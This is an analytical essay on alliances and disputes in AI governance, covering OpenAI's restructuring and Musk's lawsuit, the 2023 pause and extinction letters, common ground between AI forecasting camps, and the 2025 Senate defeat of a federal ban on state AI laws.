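In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, saying it could not raise many billions of dollars as a nonprofit. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Musk saw the announcement in advance and asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. In October 2022, after reading that the company might be worth $20 billion, he called it "a bait and switch". Altman replied that Musk had declined OpenAI's offer of equity.

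Between late 2020 and early 2021, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic. Amodei has said the group believed that larger models would keep getting more capable and that safety work had to keep up, and that it was more productive to pursue their own vision with people they trusted than to argue with someone else's. He has denied that they left over Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the explanation outsiders often gave. OpenAI's founders had made a similar choice when they refused to leave building AI safely to DeepMind. Altman's supporters can reasonably answer that founding Anthropic added one more company to the race.

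The third break came in November 2023. Sutskever and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Toner later gave examples, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who regretted his part in the removal, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety or the pace of development.

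The nonprofit's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff could leave and take much of the company's value with them. Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever in 2017 that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual. Musk's view proved more accurate in 2023, when a clear rule about who was in charge did not hold the partners together. During those five days the directors also approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. The offer arose from the leadership crisis, without any finding that Anthropic was close to AGI.

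### The campaign against the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It argued that investors wanted ordinary shares in return for the amount of money it now needed, and that the nonprofit, with a large stake in the company, would become one of the best-funded charities in history. A second alliance formed in response, this time against OpenAI. A charity's assets must keep serving its charitable purpose. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could enforce that rule, so the campaign focused on them.

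In April 2025, one group of former employees and scholars published an open letter, "Not for Private Gain", asking the attorneys general to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in control. Its signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Many of them feared that a company answering to investors would cut corners on a dangerous technology. Another group, of more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labor organizations, had different priorities. They asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate, to make sure that OpenAI paid the full value of its charitable assets, and to move those assets to an independent charity. People could support this demand without any view on AGI, which made it an incompletely theorized agreement about charity law.

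OpenAI's competitors also wanted to stop the conversion. Meta asked Bonta to block it in December 2024. Musk was suing separately, and in February 2025 he led an investor group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board refused the offer. This alignment resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, and it caused trouble for the nonprofits in the Baptist role. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics for information about any ties to Musk, saying it wanted to know who was behind the criticism. Two of the groups, Encode and the Midas Project, said that Musk did not fund them and that OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics.

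In May 2025 OpenAI dropped part of the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control, citing talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The campaigners stayed together and wrote again to say that formal control was not enough. Research on earlier movements might have suggested that they would split up after this partial victory. One reason they didn't may be that OpenAI had not yet settled the details, so the threat remained.

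The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new corporation and the right to more stock if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion.

| What campaigners asked for | What the final terms gave them |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them |
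| Safety ahead of profit | On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission; a foundation committee can halt a release |
| Limits on investors' returns | None; the old caps ended |
| Nonprofit ownership of AGI | No such guarantee |
| An independent charity holding the assets | No; the foundation kept its stake, and nearly all its directors also sit on the corporation's board |

The campaigners won most of what they wanted on formal control and much less on money and independence. The overlap between the boards matters because most of the directors who are supposed to discipline the company also run it. The attorneys general could answer that they had secured binding promises where the original plan offered none, and that refusing the plan would have meant a long court case with an uncertain result. It is hard to tell how much the campaign achieved without access to the negotiations,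 because the two offices had their own legal duties and were already investigating.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued in a California court in February 2024, then withdrew the case and filed a new one in federal court that August. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of using money he had donated to a charity to build a business that enriched them, with Microsoft's help. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) reported that he wanted at least $79 billion. He also wanted Altman off the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

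Brockman's private notes from November 2017 were Musk's best evidence. Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight in which Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. On this account, Altman and Brockman abandoned the founding aim first in private, and then in public when they gave investors a claim on something donors had paid for.

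OpenAI says that Musk agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit arm, demanded control of that arm, and quit when he was refused. Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting OpenAI to stay an essentially "philanthropic endeavor", but fuller notes of the call they quoted show him asking how to move from a nonprofit to a for-profit company of that kind. OpenAI says that Brockman was debating in his notes whether to accept Musk's conditions, and that he never accepted them because he decided it would be deceptive to do so and convert to a for-profit later. Altman told a conference in December 2024 that he felt "tremendously sad" about the dispute but regarded Musk as a competitor, ABC News reported in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

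Musk and OpenAI each have their strongest case on a different part of the original agreement. Musk can show that OpenAI gave up its purely nonprofit structure and most of its openness, though he had accepted in 2016 that it would become less open and was ready in 2017 to change its structure. OpenAI can show that Musk asked for the kind of control the founders had united to prevent, though he said it would be temporary. His willingness to accept a for-profit company under his own leadership also doesn't mean that he consented to one led by someone else.

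The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On May 18 a jury of nine took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that the verdict form had the jurors answer only questions about the deadline, so they did not decide whether anyone had broken a promise or misused the donations.

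Musk said that the ruling set a precedent for looting charities and that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would have a hard time, because the date the deadline passed was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Even if he won on that point, another court would still have to decide who had abandoned the founding aim.

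## AI ethics and AI safety researchers: the 2023 letters and later attempts at common ground

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety often support similar rules but distrust each other's reasons, whereas OpenAI's founders shared the same fears but fell out over who should be in charge. In 2021, two years before the dispute between the two camps drew wide attention, Stix and Maas made a detailed case for an incompletely theorized agreement between them.

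### The 2021 proposal

Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Maas belonged to a Cambridge center that studies threats to human survival. They wrote about "near-term" and "long-term" researchers, roughly those in AI ethics and those in AI safety.

Researchers disagree partly over evidence, including how likely a danger must be before it justifies action and what counts as a sign of it. When a current system fails in a way its designers didn't intend, some researchers see a small version of a future loss of control, while others think the comparison proves nothing. Stix and Maas also named values as a source of division but said little about them.

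Stix and Maas focused mainly on tactics. Researchers who expect much larger changes to swamp today's harms have little reason to work on those harms, and those who think future AI will look nothing like today's have little reason to write rules for it now. Stix and Maas thought people exaggerated both problems. Surveillance and job automation, for example, will probably become more disruptive as AI improves, and a society that handles them badly will be more vulnerable to later dangers.

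They also warned that a divided field loses influence. In 2003 the nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued in public, and media coverage caricatured their field as two hostile sides. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. The scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s also did better. They agreed closely on concrete goals, won over officials, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defenses. But three selected cases can't show that unity produces influence. AI researchers also disagree about what the danger is, while the biologists and the missile scientists seem to have largely agreed on theirs.

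Stix and Maas proposed four joint projects: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, international rules for military AI, protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation, and limits on tools that let authorities shape what citizens see and believe. A near-term researcher might support the limits on these tools because they dislike surveillance as a business, and a long-term researcher might support them for fear that one generation could use the tools to impose its values on every later one.

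They conceded that a new question can break such an agreement, since nobody has worked out its limits. Cooperating early on one policy might also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better one. The worst result would be agreement on a phrase like "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute without producing a policy.

### The pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The signers asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. They also wanted watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm from AI, and new regulators. The letter has 31,810 signatures. According to *Communications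 of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company did not.

The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Three days after the letter became public, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

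They objected that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" overstate what AI systems can do and lead people to trust the output and to blame a machine for what its builders did. The institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that AI already rivaled humans at many tasks and that no natural law prevented it from rivaling them at others. It added that even people who consider human-level AI hype have reason to worry, since researchers had shown in 2022 that a drug-design model could design chemical weapons.

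The charge of exaggeration looks weaker in late 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had published a critique of the pause letter, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, still maintains in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that it began as marketing. The point about blame doesn't depend on who is right, because companies can be held responsible for capable products as easily as for incapable ones.

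Gebru and colleagues also wrote that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" from AI. They listed exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The letter did mention propaganda, lost jobs and unelected tech leaders, so "none" was too strong, but it didn't mention the workers traumatized by filtering AI output or the artists whose work companies had taken.

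The institute replied that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges" and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against present harms. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because even if one person can worry about both kinds of harm, a legislative committee has time for only so many hearings. Neither side's letters included data on whether warnings about extinction take time and money from work on discrimination.

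The last objection was to the letter's background in longtermism, which is, loosely, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today. Gebru and colleagues called longtermism a dangerous ideology and associated the institute with hopes of enhanced posthumans colonizing space. They also pointed to a footnote that gave eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects, although eugenics has done real harm and still does. But many people signed for other reasons. Bengio signed because "machines can now converse with us and pretend to be human beings." Anyone who expects superhuman AI within ten years can also fear its effects on people alive today.

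The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signers first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. By then an ethics researcher could accept or reject its framing but not change it. This was a missed opportunity, since the critics shared the letter's opposition to leaving decisions about AI to unelected tech leaders, and wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs.

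### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on May 30, 2023, declares in a single sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wanted experts who privately worried about extinction to see how many others did too. More than 350 people had signed by the first day, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

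Altman signed the extinction statement, which committed OpenAI to nothing, after not signing the pause letter, which would have stopped OpenAI's largest training runs. He may have thought a pause was the wrong remedy, but critics suspected a commercial motive, because talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful and draws attention away from lawsuits over copyright and privacy. Publicity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Meta's leaders, who also had a product to promote, did not sign the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

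In the same release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that society should confront alongside extinction, but the statement left them out. Bender and Alex Hanna objected in Scientific American that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. In June, more than 150 researchers and policy specialists, including Gebru, signed a statement from the main academic conference on AI fairness, as reported in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. They wrote that their field already had tools to "design, audit, or resist AI systems" and urged lawmakers to use them.

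| Text, 2023 | What it called for | Prominent names | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | A six-month halt in training beyond GPT-4; new regulation | Bengio, Russell, Musk | Exploited workers; a clear test of "more powerful" |
| Stochastic Parrots reply, March | Disclosure of training data and designs; builders accountable for outputs | Gebru, Bender, Mitchell | Any safeguard against loss of control |
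| Extinction statement, May | Global priority for extinction risk | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Any policy; present harms |
| Fairness conference statement, June | Use of existing research and tools | Gebru, Alondra Nelson | Extinction; any named law |

The pause letter proposed an action specific enough for people to support for different reasons, as in the agreements Sunstein describes, but it also included a theory of digital minds that put off possible allies. The extinction statement gave a reason to act but proposed no action, so its signers still had to argue about what to do.

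A few people tried to connect the camps that year. Nelson, a former White House science adviser, signed the June statement and wrote that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserved urgent attention. In October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, the youth group that later became Encode, issued a joint letter asking for three specific US policies to address current and future harms. The letter was much closer to what Stix and Maas had proposed.

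### Whether there are two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argued that the quarrel had made the field look more divided than it was. They relied heavily on news coverage, blogs and social media posts, withheld some references to protect individuals, and did no survey of their own. The paper is therefore a good source on the accusations in circulation, but it can't show how many researchers believe them.

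The deepest difference they found may be over how likely AI systems are to escape human control. If the chance is negligible, spending heavily to prevent it is wasteful, and people who urge such spending can look insincere. The camps also differ in the values that Stix and Maas passed over. Safety researchers tend to want the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. But members of both camps distrust the companies' promises, support many of the same regulations, and worry that design flaws will be hard to reverse.

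Bristow and colleagues worry most about ideological sorting, in which opinions on separate questions line up until each person fits one of two groups. In a sorted field, someone who fears extinction also favors closed models and dismisses work on bias, and people split into the same two sides on every new question. When opinions are mixed, people who disagree about open models may be allies on liability, which gives them a reason to keep talking to each other. A mixed field also has more "surprising validators", people whose agreement with the other side carries weight because nobody expected it.

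The mechanism is plausible, and it fits the finding that brokers help coalitions form. But Bristow and colleagues took it from research on political conflict and did not measure how sorted AI researchers are. They give no count for their belief that only a minority reject bridge-building. Being a surprising validator can also be difficult, as MacKinnon found when she had to keep defending her work with conservatives in Indianapolis.

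Their examples of successful cooperation are modest and specific. Without having to agree about digital minds, researchers from different camps signed open letters asking the EU to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act, asking for limits on nonconsensual deepfakes, and asking for legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems.

### Opponents write down what they share

Two groups with opposed forecasts tried another method in 2025. In April, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did, within a decade. Twelve days later, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of their theses, including that advanced AI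 would spread slowly. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, renamed AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground was hard to find.

But in July some of them had met at a workshop run by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted a list of points they agreed on, and the others rewrote it until it matched their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published eleven points that November in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

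Many of the points depend on their definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, including learning and working independently, but faster and more cheaply.

| What both sides accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal | Whether a lab could build it without slow feedback from the real world |
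| AI may soon match experts on most existing tests | How much the tests reveal about real jobs |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple errands | How long such failures will last |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend | Whether other controls could contain superhuman AI |
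| Today's AI must not control critical systems | Whether later systems, with rigorous proof of safety, might |
| Companies should report on safety and accept independent audits | Nothing stated |
| Governments need their own AI expertise | Nothing stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether AI that automates AI research would set off an explosion of progress |

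Neither side changed its forecasts to reach a middle position. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The joint essay in Asterisk avoids one of the dangers in Stix and Maas's proposal by putting each disagreement next to the agreement it limits, so readers can see where the agreement ends.

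The pairing differed slightly from the one in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt many claims about superintelligence but welcome much of what AI can do. Gebru and Bender did not take part, and Bender would probably not endorse the point about AI's spread through the economy. *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) calls it "untenable" to recognize the technology's harms and still make room for responsible use. The point about reporting and audits is closer to what Gebru, Bender and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors had demanded.

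### The common ground after November 2026

On November 10, 2026, a year after the joint essay, both groups published new positions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They used figures from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, which had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. In August, the most aggressive model by Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

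All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to the joint essay's definition of strong AGI, so the essay's forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 is no longer shared. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

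Kapoor and his co-authors did not follow them. They were announcing STABL, a research organization whose premise is that how quickly people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They accept that slowing change can provide more time. But they criticize people who rely mainly on slowing AI's progress, and say that some of the industry's strongest critics share its executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and his colleagues would put more effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand AI's harms.

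Most of the other ten points, such as audits, government expertise and a ban on AI control of critical systems, make sense whether strong AGI is one year away or fifty. The warning about secret progress matters more if Lifland and colleagues are right. But the list doesn't address a pause, which is now what Lifland and colleagues most want. The two groups could therefore support the same transparency bill and still oppose each other on a pause.

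They had also planned to develop measurements that would show which future was coming. The early evidence has not brought them closer to agreement. Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate of faster progress. Kapoor and colleagues had expert reviewers judge research papers written by leading AI agents, and the reviewers rejected the papers. Both results could be correct, since AI might speed up the parts of research that are easy to check while still failing at open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in the joint essay that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful.

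## Blocking a federal ban on state AI laws, 2025

In the same month that the CSET workshop produced its list of shared views, a much larger group of opponents won a vote in the US Senate. They did not agree on any AI policy, but they all objected to a clause in that year's federal budget bill.

### The proposal and the case for it

The clause would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. It covered existing state laws as well as future ones. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed the bill containing the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterward that she hadn't known the ban was there.

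The ban's supporters chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to spending and revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios (2025) reported that this backfired. The bill offered $500 million in new money, but opponents warned that states with AI laws could also lose their share of an existing $42 billion broadband program. Split evenly among fifty states, the new money would be $10 million each, which a large state could do without, while the existing program would be $840 million each.

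Microsoft and Meta made the ban their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it. Their best argument was the burden of fifty sets of rules. A company usually offers the same model in every state. If each state has its own rules on testing, disclosure and liability, the company must either build different versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere, in which case one large state's legislature sets policy for people who can't vote for it. The burden is also heavier for small companies, because lawyers to track fifty statutes cost about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The Justice Department later argued in a memo that a patchwork of "50 different regulatory regimes" is hardest on start-ups. Supporters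 added that the resulting delay would help China.

This is a good argument for a national law, but the ban did not come with one. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* called preemption with no replacement unprecedented, and said it got further than many of its supporters had expected. Supporters could answer that Congress is slow, and that a pause would keep states from entrenching bad rules while it worked. But ten years is a long pause, and with state laws blocked, the companies would have had little reason to want a national one.

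### The opponents and their reasons

State officials objected to losing their powers. Forty attorneys general wrote that the ban would wipe out existing state protections without replacing them and would keep attorneys general from "fulfilling their mandate to protect consumers", according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, said they supported the president's vision of "American AI dominance" but not a clause that took away states' power to protect their citizens.

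StateScoop reported that "more than 260" state legislators signed the main letter against the ban. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium* counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, a total of 260, from all fifty states. A smaller figure that also circulates, 62 legislators from 32 states, refers to a different letter, described in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*.

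Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws that protect children online. In its *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025), Common Sense Media objected that the clause forced states to choose between those laws and broadband money. Parents whose children had died because of online harms also appealed to senators. In Texas, the Republican state senator Angela Paxton had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI, and the legislature would not meet again for two years. She told Transformer that Texas should remain a "light touch" state on regulation.

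Musicians and other artists feared losing state laws against AI copies of their voices and faces. That mattered most in Tennessee, the home of the country music industry and of Senator Marsha Blackburn, the ban's most outspoken Republican critic. Teamsters union president Sean O'Brien called the ban "a disaster for communities and working people", The Dallas Express reported. Other opponents included the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals (CalMatters, 2025).

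People in the AI safety faction also opposed the ban because states were the most likely source of binding rules on frontier labs. Later in 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring developers of the largest models to plan against catastrophes. The ban would have made those laws unenforceable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, helped organize the opposition. But its president, Brad Carson, put children, artists and consumers first when explaining the ban's defeat. He said the ban had threatened so many popular laws that it mobilized people across the country.

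The populists objected to the ban because of who would benefit from it. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's show to attack it as an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*. On the left, Ed Markey predicted the ban would bring a "Dark Age for the environment, our children, and marginalized communities."

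Paxton and Markey would probably vote against each other's AI bills. They could work together because removing the clause let each state choose its own approach, so Texas could keep regulating lightly and Massachusetts could regulate heavily. This makes a ban on state laws unusually easy for people who disagree to oppose together. Most fights over AI policy end with one rule for everyone, so some of them would have to lose.

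### The last three days

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. The ban would last five years instead of ten, and it would exempt state laws that protected children online or people's names, images and likenesses. The exemptions were a side deal aimed at two groups of opponents, the child-safety campaigners and the artists. The compromise offered the other opponents only a shorter ban.

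Blackburn's vote may have been decisive. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, and Transformer names three who had already rebelled: Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. If all 47 Democrats and independents joined them, there would be 50 votes to remove the ban, and an amendment fails on a tie. Blackburn would have been the 51st. (This is an inference from the names, because the Senate never voted while the ban still had a chance.)

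On Monday critics attacked the deal's wording. The exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and states would have to prove that theirs did not, according to Axios (2025). A law about chatbots and children burdens AI more than other products almost by definition, so a company could use this condition to challenge a law the exemptions were meant to protect. Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) argued that the senators had made the ban worse. A letter from 130 organizations made the same objection to the burden clause.

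Davis and Bannon spent the day urging listeners to call the Senate. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. The two men also privately offered to support Blackburn if she dropped the deal and asked Trump's team to keep the president quiet. Davis said later that Google and Meta had the ban "in the bag" at ten that morning.

Cruz refused to remove the burden clause, and Blackburn withdrew that night. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, credits the letter from the 130 organizations. Davis credits his own campaign and Bannon's, and Cruz blamed "outside interests". These events all happened within about a day, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Davis also had an obvious interest in claiming the win.

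Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in proposing an amendment to remove the ban entirely. The Senate passed it by 99 to 1 early on Tuesday, July 1, during a 27-hour voting session. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill two days later.

The side deal failed partly because the concession was uncertain. In the earlier example of three partners, the concession was certain and worth 45, while staying in the alliance was worth 40. If there is a one-in-five chance that a court will void the concession, it is worth only 36, and the partner should stay. The burden clause created that kind of doubt. The other blockers also gave Blackburn more to lose by leaving and offered a reward for coming back.

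But coming back also had drawbacks for Blackburn. IAPP reported that the leaders of both commerce committees were frustrated with her, and that bills she had championed on children's safety and artists' likenesses had become much less likely to pass.

### What the 99 to 1 vote measured

The vote is weak evidence of how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, since even Cruz, the ban's main backer in the Senate, voted to remove it. According to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, he acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the ban was probably lost, and a Republican who voted to keep it would have gained nothing and gone on record as siding with technology companies against children and musicians.

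Monday morning, when both Cruz and Davis thought the compromise had enough votes, is a better guide to the real division. Cruz said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. That suggests the Senate was split roughly in half, and that perhaps 45 or more senators changed sides overnight. Still, the scramble to avoid defending the ban suggests that its supporters did not think they could explain it to voters.

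They had some reason to worry. In a Gallup survey cited by Matsui (2025), 80 percent of American adults, and 79 percent of Republicans, thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security. But people who want rules may be happy for Congress to write them, so the survey doesn't show that they would object to preemption itself.

Many of the senators who removed the ban also wanted a national law. Cantwell said the vote would let Congress work on "a new federal framework". Blackburn objected to the order of events, saying "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress had passed protections of its own. That December, Blackburn, who had done the most to stop preemption in July, introduced a bill for a single national AI framework. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*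 describes the bill as putting the administration's deregulatory approach into law. The bill offered a version of preemption, but Blackburn had not changed her position.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Within weeks of the vote, a coalition of the organizations that had fought the ban wrote to congressional leaders to oppose any attempt to revive it. In November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). This time they hoped to put it in the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into that bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Republican leaders left the language out of the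 bill.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. "You have to have a central source of approval", he said at the signing, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Markey said the industry had got its way after "two defeats in Congress".

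An executive order is much weaker than the ban. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the order did not itself preempt or invalidate any state law. It could only start a process in which courts might strike laws down one at a time. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House also said it would not challenge state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, the laws that had brought so many people into the fight in June.

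The order was harder for the MAGA populists to oppose than the budget bill had been, because Trump had now taken a side. In the summer they could attack Sacks and Cruz without attacking Trump, who never took a specific public position on the ban, according to Axios (2025). Many Republicans in the states did not follow him, contrary to what studies of the antiwar movement would suggest. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. In Illinois, a bill requiring independent audits of the largest AI developers passed almost unanimously. Defying a president may be easier in a state capitol than in Congress, because state legislators who do so are also defending their legislature's powers.

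### What the lawsuits had achieved by late 2026

The Justice Department's first target was Colorado, which had passed a law in 2024 against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the department moved to join the suit on April 24. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It did not base its case on the burden of fifty sets of rules. A victory on equal protection grounds would threaten other state laws about bias but do little against laws on child safety or catastrophic risk.

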